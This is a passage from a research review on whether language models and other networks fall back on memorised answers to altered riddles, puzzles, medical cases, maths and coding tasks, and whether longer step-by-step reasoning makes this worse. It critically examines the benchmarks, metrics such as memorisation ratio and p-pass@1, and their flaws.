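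But a model can give correct answers without using separate internal steps. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that a model generalised reasonably well to new sentence structures while relying partly on features unrelated to syntax, and concluded that the model's internal solution was not compositional.

Language models show the same mixture. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave them two-step questions, such as the birth year of a film's director. When Llama 3 (3B), a small model, could do each step separately, it still failed to combine them 20 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the largest. It was 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model that could do some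 working before it answered.

The researchers then looked inside the 3B model for the intermediate answer on questions it got right. When the model was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the opposite appeared clearly partway through its processing. The director never appeared when it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. This direct route was more common on tasks where the same shift in the model's internal space leads from each question to its answer. The route the model took was only weakly related to its accuracy.

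A missing intermediate result therefore doesn't prove that an answer is wrong or copied. Chang and colleagues also point out that the decoding method used here can miss intermediate results that a model stores in a form unrelated to any word. Khandelwal and Pavlick guarded against this with a second decoding method and with interventions on the model, which gave similar results. But they chose functions that models might have learned in their original training, so a direct route may have been enough. Their experiment can't show how well the direct route would work on a combination new to the model.

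### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

In the COGITAO experiment with T, R and M, the explanations lead to different outputs for "move up, then rotate".

| Explanation | Expected output | Observation that would support it | Made so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network ignores one letter | "rotate" alone or "move up" alone | Changing the ignored letter has no effect | Not in COGITAO; DataAlchemy's printed error fits |
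| It stores pairs as units | a trained pair that shares a letter, such as "mirror, then rotate" | The two operations have no separate internal representation | Yes, in the arithmetic task of Zhang and colleagues |
| It swaps equivalent fragments | nothing in particular | Accuracy rises with the number of shared contexts | Yes, by Chang and colleagues with random tables |
| The data leave the answer open | the result of another consistent rule, such as "rotate and move down" | Examples that settle the meaning raise accuracy | Tried in COGITAO, with no gain |
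| Small slips accumulate | a near miss of the right grid | Wrong outputs differ from the right one in a few cells | Yes, for COGITAO's pairs of moves |

The published stubbornness scores combine the top two rows, because both kinds of output match a trained sequence. The matches in the run that scored 73.3 percent could all be plain rotations, or they could be mirrored shapes. A list of which sequence each output matched would show which, without any new training.

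Repeating the run with different random seeds would also help. "Skip T" and "skip R" fit the training data equally well, so if networks ignore letters, some should only rotate the shape and others only move it. If every seed gave the same familiar answer, something in the architecture or the data would have to favour it.

To tell with more certainty whether the network ignored a letter or stored a pair, researchers would need to look inside it. They could replace the internal signal for T with a blank while the network processes "T R", and see whether the output changes. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues leave the study of internal representations to future work. They trained Grid-TF on a consumer graphics card, so the experiment would need little computing power.

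## Do large language models give the familiar answer to altered problems?

Large language models often give the familiar answer to an altered problem, but the rate varies widely between models and kinds of problem. Researchers can't calculate a stubbornness score without a list of the model's training tasks. Instead, they change a detail of a famous problem so that its known answer becomes wrong, then count how often the model still gives that answer.

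*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle asks whether all of them can end up the same colour, and the answer is no. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, so a model that still answers "no" has given the familiar answer to the original puzzle.

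### Counting the known answer

A model can respond to an altered problem with the familiar answer, the new correct answer or something else. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues proposed a measure that uses only the familiar and new answers. They gave question-answering models a passage in which they had replaced the answer with a different name, then asked a question about the passage. Their memorisation ratio is

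memorisation ratio = familiar answers ÷ (familiar answers + new answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 altered questions, giving the familiar answer to 30, the correct new answer to 50 and some other answer to 20. Its memorisation ratio is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 37.5 percent, while familiar answers make up 30 of its 50 errors, or 60 percent. Leaving the other 20 answers out of the ratio makes it easier to compare models of different skill. But a model that gave two familiar answers, one new answer and 97 garbled ones would have a ratio of 67 percent, so the ratio should be reported with the raw counts.

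Wu and colleagues altered whole tasks instead of single problems in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, they asked models to add numbers in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. GPT-4 and other models of the time kept some of their ability on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. A drop in accuracy doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were the ordinary base-10 sums.

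*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) reports an early test of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 20 altered problems from a coding-practice site. Codex failed 17 of them, and its wrong answers often solved the original problem. When asked to print the product of a set of numbers instead of the sum, it still printed the sum.

### Famous puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as few words as possible. All ten models they tested did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent, and GPT-4o from 75.3 to 19.6 percent.

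Four annotators then read the full solutions from eight of the models and counted the wrong ones that reproduced the original solution almost exactly. The counts ranged from 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These solutions made up between 28 and 60 percent of all errors, depending on the model.

Another reasoning model, o1, correctly answered "yes" to the altered chameleon puzzle, but its solution worked through the old proof of impossibility and found that the contradiction no longer appeared. The solution did not mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up. Comparing only final answers would miss this reliance on the old proof.

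To test whether the fame of the originals caused the errors, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs. All nine models in this test did better on the retold versions, by 5 (o3) to 19 (GPT-4o) percentage points. The logic was the same in both versions, so the improvement is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle makes errors more likely.

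However, resemblance doesn't explain all of the errors. The models still got between 20 and 52 percent of the retold puzzles wrong, although the researchers meant the answers to be obvious. The models may have recognised the old puzzles despite the new settings, or they may have found the easy versions harder than people would. Two of the tested models also drafted the retold versions, so the new wording may have been clearer as well as less familiar.

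*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low accuracy on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. The best model, o3, solved 59.7 percent, and GPT-4o solved 29.5 percent. The researchers attribute most of the errors to recalled solutions and needless elaboration. But their error categories cover types of faulty logic, such as unsupported assumptions, and don't show whether the model gave the original puzzle's answer.

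### Riddles with the trick removed

More recently, in *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and people. They collected 30 riddles and wrote a version of each that needs no trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

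The researchers gave all 60 riddles to nine models, ten times each, which produced 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the responses, and a person who marked 240 of them largely agreed with it. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column comes from a separate memory test.

| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
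|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

On average, the models got 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the rest on the altered riddles, and without it the average on those would be about 46 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones.

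Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. However, they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does some thinking by default, that could explain part of its lead. Either way, the experiment can't show how the models other than Gemini would do with extended thinking.

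Some familiar answers also counted as correct because the researchers accepted any answer that logically solved the riddle. For example, a model could say that the cowboy left on Monday on a horse called Sunday. Accepting only the intended answer led to the same overall conclusion.

### Memory of the riddles

To test memory, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were others that no model could complete. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones.

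The researchers then tested whether recalling a particular riddle affected accuracy on its genuine and altered versions. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the genuine version by 1.43 and the altered one by 0.76. That increase would lower a model's chance of solving an altered riddle from 50 percent to about 43 percent.

The effects on the original and altered riddles go in opposite directions, as one would expect if models retrieve stored answers. A riddle that was merely easy to understand should have been easier in both versions. The effect on altered riddles is modest, though, and a model that recalls a riddle doesn't have to give the familiar answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved more than twice as many of the altered ones.

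### People and models on the same riddles

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the riddles to 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each person answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. They got 50.5 percent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones right, whereas the models did better on the genuine riddles.

The two groups also made different kinds of errors. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8 percent of the altered riddles they got wrong, while people had read literally 57.6 percent of the genuine riddles they got wrong. People's results on altered riddles show that the models' figure was not inevitable, even though a literal reading of an altered riddle usually gives the right answer. People got 19.5 percent of the altered riddles wrong but looked for a trick in only 11.6 percent of all altered riddles, so looking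 for a trick can explain at most about 60 percent of their errors.

A model can look for a trick without giving the original answer, so the 90.8 percent doesn't measure how often models gave the familiar answer. For example, one altered riddle describes something that lives when fed and thrives when given water. The original answer, "fire", would count as a search for a trick, but so would any new metaphorical answer. The researchers could measure how often models gave the familiar answer by comparing each wrong response with the answer to the original riddle.

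The comparison with people has another weakness. The researchers excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' responses to riddles the models had memorised. This exclusion removed only eight responses, but it makes the human group resemble Luchins's control group, who had never practised the long water-jar formula. People who had just learned the original riddles might also give the old answers to the altered ones, so a fairer comparison would teach people the originals first.

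### A changed detail in a medical case

Defaulting to a familiar answer could do more harm in medicine than in riddles. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark named after the Einstellung effect, the mental set that Luchins demonstrated. It has 5,383 pairs of patient cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, the altered case keeps most of the original's details but replaces the evidence that distinguishes one diagnosis from a close alternative.

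In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden, sharp chest pain and a family history of collapsed lung. In the original case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is a second collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate, which counts only pairs where the model got the original case right:

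R<sub>bias</sub> = (altered cases given the original diagnosis) ÷ (original cases diagnosed correctly)

Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs and gets 50 of the original cases right. On the altered versions of those 50, it repeats the original diagnosis 25 times, gives the new correct diagnosis 15 times and names another disease 10 times. Its Bias Trap Rate is 25 ÷ 50, or 50 percent. Its memorisation ratio is 25 ÷ (25 + 15), or 62.5 percent.

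Chen and colleagues tested 17 existing systems: ten general language models, five medical ones and two that combine several model calls. The table shows some of them. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. Like the Bias Trap Rate, they cover only pairs where the model got the original case right. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original cases correct | Bias Trap Rate | Altered cases correct | Memorisation ratio |
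|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 60.9 | 20.5 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 54.2 | 25.6 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5 | 43.3 | 28.1 | 61 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0 | 66.1 | 15.9 | 81 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 63 |

Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, had the highest Bias Trap Rate of the 17 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest of the general ones. Lingshu-7B had the lowest, but it got few of the original cases right and often named a third disease for the altered ones. Its memorisation ratio was close to GPT-5's.

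A model that chose at random between the two diagnoses would have a Bias Trap Rate of 50 percent, so GPT-5's rate means little by itself. Its memorisation ratio is more informative. Random choice would also give a ratio of 50 percent, but all 17 systems had ratios between 54 and 81 percent, so they favoured the original diagnosis over the new one.

It is less clear that they did so because the original diagnosis was familiar. Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally probable, and none of the cases is famous. A model that overlooked the changed detail would repeat its first diagnosis whether the disease was common or rare. Editing some cases from a common disease to a rare one, and others from rare to common, would help separate these explanations. Familiarity probably matters if models stick to the common disease more often than to the rare one, but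 if they stick to both equally, they are probably missing the detail.

Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its Bias Trap Rate, but they also argue that larger models form stronger expectations, which make them less able to notice contrary evidence. Their results don't support this well. In the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 54.2 percent at 14 billion parameters to 43.5 percent at 32 billion, then barely changed at 235 billion. The sizes of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not public, so their high rates can't show whether larger models do worse.

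Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also helped validate the cases by judging whether each altered case pointed to its new diagnosis. A pair needed approval from at least two of them, which could have favoured these models by removing cases they judged wrongly. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1 percent, so flawed cases are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

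The models were also better at recognising a correct diagnosis than at finding it. Every pair had at least two of the three votes, so the judges accepted at least two-thirds of the new diagnoses on average. When the same models had to diagnose the altered cases themselves, they got only 20 to 29 percent right, even among pairs where they had solved the original.

### Old methods on new mathematics problems

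In mathematics, a model may reuse an old method without giving the old answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two altered versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Both versions have new answers. The old method still works on the "simple" version but fails on the "hard" one.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini got 94.3 percent of the originals right, 95.0 percent of the simple versions and 78.5 percent of the hard ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.5, 58.4 and 38.7 percent. The hard versions require more advanced mathematics, so even a model that never falls back on familiar solutions should do worse on them.

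The researchers therefore looked at the errors in two ways. They read 20 errors on hard versions where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed 40 percent of those by o1-mini and 25 percent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to memorisation. They also counted every wrong answer that matched the original problem's answer. The share was much lower by this measure, at 15 percent for o1-mini (9 of 60 errors) and 7.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (13 of 171).

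Two examples show why the counts differ. In the first, the original problem is to find the chance that three people picked at random from ten at a round table were sitting side by side, which is 1/12. The hard version also requires the person who speaks second to be sitting between the other two, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the speaking order and answered 1/12, so both methods would catch this error. In the second example, the original problem is to find all solutions to an equation, and the hard version is to find only the smallest solution to a changed equation. o1-mini listed two solutions to the new equation, so it followed the old instruction but did not give the old answer.

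Checking whether a model's answer matches the original problem's answer therefore misses some reuse of old solutions, while reading the errors requires judgement and covers few cases. If the researchers read 20 errors from each model, the true share behind o1-mini's 40 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent. A model's results on the same problem can also vary between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem in half of 20 attempts, and the researchers traced only 30 percent of its failures to the old solution.

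Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which guarantees that the model has seen them. This helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 57 hard problems it had previously failed but failed 27 it had previously solved. For o1-mini, there were 24 new successes and 24 new failures. The researchers see the new failures as a sign that the example misled the models, but some answers would have changed on a second run anyway. Repeating the test without the example would show how many.

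### Rewritten programming tasks

Programs should be easier to check than mathematical reasoning because researchers can run them. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of logic in each task from two coding benchmarks. For example, a task to convert a number to binary became a task to write its binary digits in reverse.

On the harder benchmark, BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-32B solved 44 percent of the original tasks and 27 percent of the changed ones. It solved 41 percent when the researchers reworded the tasks without changing what the program should do, so new wording can't explain most of the drop. On the easier benchmark, the model did slightly better on the changed tasks than on the originals.

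The researchers' index of harmful memorisation multiplies the relative drop in accuracy by the average similarity between the model's programs and the original solutions. It doesn't measure the share of errors caused by reusing the original solution. A correct program for a changed task will also resemble the original, because only one piece of logic differs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't prove that a task was in the training data.

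A simple, direct way to count familiar answers would be to take each program that fails the changed task and run the original task's tests on it. A program that passes them has solved the original problem, even if its code looks nothing like the published solution.

### Presumed familiarity and suspected misprints

All of these designs assume that the model is familiar with the original problem. For riddles, the memory test supports this directly. MATH allows another check because it is divided into a training set, which developers often use, and a test set, which they are supposed to leave out of training. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3 percent of the original problems from the training set and 5.2 percent of those from the test set. On the simple altered versions, it solved 7 to 8 percent from each set, so it had evidently learned something specific to the training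 problems.

Yet only 13 of MetaMath-13B's 258 errors on the simple versions matched the answer to the original problem. Familiarity with a problem can therefore raise a model's score on the original without making the model repeat the old answer when the problem changes.

The designs also assume that the familiar answer is a mistake, but people often misquote riddles, and a model given a famous riddle with one odd detail might reasonably guess that the user meant the original. Asking how a cowboy could leave on Monday also implies that there is something to explain. Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that expecting a trick is a sensible inference from how riddles usually work, and reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. That describes the behaviour fairly, but it doesn't show whether the models misread the question or read it correctly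 and assumed the user had made an error.

The riddle prompt required one definitive answer, which made it harder to tell whether models were recalling old solutions or correcting supposed misprints. A model that treated the change as a misprint could not easily answer both versions or ask which one the user meant. The retold puzzles don't settle the question either, because a story about football fans has no famous original to misquote, so models should do better on it under either explanation.

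Models are much less likely to have treated the changes in the medical cases as misprints, because a patient's history has no well-known original. But without a well-known original, these cases are also weaker evidence that the models were repeating a familiar answer. A more famous original makes it more certain that a model has learned the answer, but also more plausible that the model treated the change as a misprint.

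Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the model that the wording is deliberate, or by asking it to restate the question before answering. A model that had assumed a misprint should then switch to the new answer. If a model restates the altered detail correctly and still gives the old answer, a clearer question would not fix the problem.

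## Does step-by-step reasoning drift back to the familiar solution?

A long chain of thought gives a language model more chances both to notice that a famous problem has changed and to return to the old solution. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning on altered problems, and most did worse with it. For two Qwen models, the drop is too large to be explained by the scoring. For several others, it is small or depends on the metric, and later tests on other problems have had mixed results.

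### Altered problems with simple answers

Jang and colleagues' test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. To make the maths problems, they had GPT-4o mini write five unusual versions of each of 220 competition problems from AIME, a selective American school competition, and MATH500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. A stronger model, o4-mini, screened the 1,100 versions, and a person with mathematical training checked those that remained.

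One original problem is to find the smallest value of x<sup>4</sup> + 4y<sup>2</sup> + 4z<sup>4</sup> when x, y and z are positive and xyz = 2. The answer is 16, which follows from a standard inequality. The altered problem adds the condition x = 1, so y = 2/z and the expression becomes 1 + 16/z<sup>2</sup> + 4z<sup>4</sup>, whose smallest value is about 20.05. The old minimum requires x = √2, so a model that answers 16 has not applied the new condition.

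A simpler example is Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, which asks how many pairs of rabbits there will be if each pair matures and then produces another pair every month. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without long thinking gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

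### Misreading or defaulting?

A model can get the rabbit puzzle wrong because it overlooked the word "infertile" or because it read the word and used the old solution anyway. To separate these cases, Jang and colleagues proposed p-pass@k, a measure of accuracy that counts only attempts in which the model took in the changed condition. They report it for single attempts (k = 1):

p-pass@1 = Σ<sub>k</sub> u<sub>k</sub>c<sub>k</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>k</sub> u<sub>k</sub>

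Here u<sub>k</sub> is 1 if attempt k took in the condition and 0 if not, and c<sub>k</sub> is 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if not.

Suppose two models each make 16 attempts at the rabbit puzzle and get three right. The first recognizes the condition in 12 attempts and the second in only four, and all the right answers come from those attempts. Both models have an ordinary accuracy of 19 percent, but p-pass@1 is 25 percent for the first and 75 percent for the second. The second model mostly misreads the puzzle, while the first usually reads it correctly and still gets it wrong, as one would expect if it were defaulting to the familiar solution.

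The table shows p-pass@1, in percent, without and then with long thinking. The first four rows compare versions of the same model with thinking off and on. The last two compare a standard model with a related reasoning model.

| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 → 38.3 | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 → 38.5 | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 |
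| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 → 65.9 | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 40.9 → 39.1 | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 |

Every score fell, but by very different amounts. On the puzzles, the two Qwen3 models lost about half their score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed. Many of the smaller differences on the maths problems are within the margins of error, which are around six or seven points either way.

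With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's ordinary accuracy on the puzzles fell from 67.7 to 37.2 percent, even though it took in the changed condition in 96 percent of attempts, up from 84. Misreading therefore can't explain the drop. On the altered AIME problems, the model took in the condition less often with thinking on, so misreading probably contributed to the drop in ordinary accuracy there.

The puzzle scores are less certain than 80 puzzles would suggest, because all of them derive from ten originals. If each original supplied eight puzzles, a model that gave the old solution to every puzzle derived from three of the originals would lose 30 percentage points.

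### Drift within the chain of thought

The second metric, the contamination ratio, measures how much of a chain of thought resembles the old solution. Jang and colleagues split each chain into paragraphs and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to compare each paragraph with two written solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as vectors. The ratio is

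contamination ratio = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[cos(**r**<sub>i</sub>, **r**<sub>orig</sub>) > cos(**r**<sub>i</sub>, **r**<sub>new</sub>)]

where n is the number of paragraphs, **r**<sub>i</sub> stands for paragraph i, **r**<sub>orig</sub> and **r**<sub>new</sub> stand for the two solutions, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't.

For example, a chain might have these five paragraphs:

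| Paragraph | Similarity to original solution | Similarity to new solution | Counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | no |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | no |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes |

Its contamination ratio is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent.

Jang and colleagues found that p-pass@1 hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40 percent, then fell sharply. When reasoning models reached a wrong answer, the later parts of their reasoning were also more contaminated than the earlier parts. Standard models showed no consistent trend. The researchers conclude that a model can recover after considering the old solution, but not once that solution takes up too much of its reasoning.

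Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the chains went wrong. In "interpretation overload", a model keeps reinterpreting the question instead of taking it at its plain meaning, as with the rabbits. In "input distrust", it treats a condition as a typing or translation error. One altered puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic task of moving a stack of discs between pegs, but a model treated the "not" as a typo. The riddle experiments had the same problem with suspected misprints, and here it is visible in the model's written reasoning. In "partial instruction attention", a model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones. Jang and colleagues don't report how common each pattern was.

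### What the two metrics miss

The contamination ratio is only loosely related to whether a model followed the old solution. In the example, the two similarities for paragraph 3 are almost equal, but it counts as much as paragraph 5. Every paragraph has to count for one solution or the other, even one that contains only "let me check that again". A paragraph in which the model explains why the usual Tower of Hanoi moves don't apply could easily count as contaminated, because it uses the vocabulary of the old solution.

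The link between contamination and accuracy also comes partly from how contamination is measured. The new solution is the correct one, so a chain of reasoning that never finds it will tend to resemble it less. A model that made an unrelated algebra mistake early on and spent several pages on the consequences could have a high and rising contamination ratio without ever using the old method. The 40 percent threshold therefore reflects a correlation and doesn't show that crossing it causes the failure.

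A chain of thought also does not necessarily determine the answer. Jang and colleagues use "rigidity" to mean defaulting, but *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses it to mean that an answer stays the same when experimenters remove steps from the reasoning. Removing any one step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a medical question less than 2 percent of the time. This may be because some steps repeat others, but in such a model, drift in the text could also accompany a wrong answer without causing it.

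The weak part of p-pass@1 is how it judges whether a model understood the condition. GPT-4o mini is given the question, the correct solution and the first 15 paragraphs of the model's output, and checks whether part of that output is similar to the solution. Similarity is only a proxy for understanding the condition. The published averages imply that when Qwen3-32B answered puzzles without thinking, about a third of the answers that failed this check were still right.

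The test probably also favours models that don't think at length. The judge sees only the first fifteen paragraphs, which may include all of a short answer but only the opening of a long chain of thought. When the judge can check the whole solution, answers that pass will mostly be correct. Ordinary accuracy avoids this bias, and by that measure QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on the puzzles (38.4 percent against 30.2), although its p-pass@1 was slightly lower. The large drops for the two Qwen3 models appear in both measures.

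Neither metric measures whether a wrong answer was the familiar one. For the problem with xyz = 2, checking this would only have required counting how many models answered 16.

Some of the answers in the key are also wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of the altered maths problems with their solutions, and three are faulty. The first is to find the values of x that satisfy (x<sup>2</sup> + 2x + 1) ÷ (x<sup>2</sup> − 1) = 2. The key gives both 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. The second is to find the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is smaller, at 1/84. The third is to find a least value that doesn't exist.

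These mistakes could lower every model's score, but they may lower reasoning models' scores more, because a model that works for longer is more likely to find 1/84, which would be marked wrong.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) reused ReasoningTrap after removing near-duplicates and items with ambiguous or ill-defined answers. This left 52 of the 84 maths problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. On the remaining puzzles, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, got 73.3 percent right, about twice the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with thinking on the full set. The smaller model was released later and answered a different selection of puzzles, and both differences could contribute to the gap. Lee and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results don't show whether the effect of thinking would remain on the cleaned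 set.

### Cutting the thinking short

If models drift back to the old solution as they think, stopping them earlier should help. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B by limiting how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it could use for thinking. When it reached the limit, they inserted a sentence saying that time was short and it had to answer now. In a separate test, they added hints that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions. The scores are p-pass@1, in percent.

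| Setting | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33.3 | 75.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 39.8 | 57.6 |
| 6,000 tokens | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| 2,000 tokens | 53.7 | 31.1 |
| No limit, with the most effective hint | 45.3 | 81.4 |

The tightest limit raised the score on altered problems by 20 points but lowered it on the originals by 44. A limit therefore helps only someone who already knows that the problem is easier than it looks.

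The limits also provide better evidence of drift than the contamination ratio does. Ordinary accuracy on the altered AIME problems was 51.5 percent with the 2,000-token limit and 29.6 percent without one. Both sets of attempts begin the same way, since the limit has no effect until the model reaches it. So in at least roughly a fifth of the attempts without the limit, the model could have answered correctly at 2,000 tokens but went on to a wrong answer, or one the key marks as wrong. The test covered only 34 problems with four attempts each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

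The hints worked better than Jang and colleagues' discussion suggests. All three raised Qwen3-32B's score on both sets of altered maths problems, by between 3 and 12 points, and none lowered p-pass@1 on the originals by more than about a point. But even with the most effective hint, the model got more than half of the altered AIME problems wrong. If suspected misprints were the main cause of the errors, telling the model that there were no misprints should have removed most of the errors.

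Shorter thinking doesn't help every model. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on altered MATH500 problems at higher reasoning effort, with a p-pass@1 of 39.1 percent at low effort, 51.8 at medium and 53.5 at high. Its score in the main comparison matches its low-effort score and is below ChatGPT-4o's 42.9 percent. At medium effort, o4-mini would have scored higher than ChatGPT-4o.

Lee and colleagues also found that stopping the reasoning early could reduce accuracy. They interrupted models when the internal state changed abruptly and confidence in the next token was very high. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this shortened the reasoning by almost two-thirds and lowered accuracy on the cleaned maths problems from 48.1 to 33.1 percent. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy stayed at 56.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that high confidence at such moments often means the model is already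 set on a wrong approach. When they instead added a sentence prompting the model to re-examine its approach, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose to 54.6 percent.

### Famous paradoxes with trivial questions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of thinking length with problems that only look like famous ones. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7 percent chance that at least two share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

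Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as the researchers gave them larger thinking budgets. The chains of thought typically opened with a remark that the problem resembled a known paradox, and the models then applied the paradox's complicated solution. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question without setting a budget, the longer answers were again less accurate in both models. The experiment with set budgets makes it less likely that this happened because going wrong makes a chain longer, which the second result alone could not rule out.

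OpenAI's o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematical statements, which normally make a question harder. They attribute this to the extra text hiding the question's resemblance to the paradox. Malek and colleagues found a similar benefit when they disguised the original puzzles by retelling them.

Longer thinking can also reduce accuracy on questions that don't resemble a famous problem. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent with longer thinking when irrelevant numbers were added to simple counting questions (such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange). A drop with longer thinking is therefore not enough to show that a model is falling back on a familiar solution. Showing that also requires the evidence from the chains of thought and from o3.

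### Models of 2026

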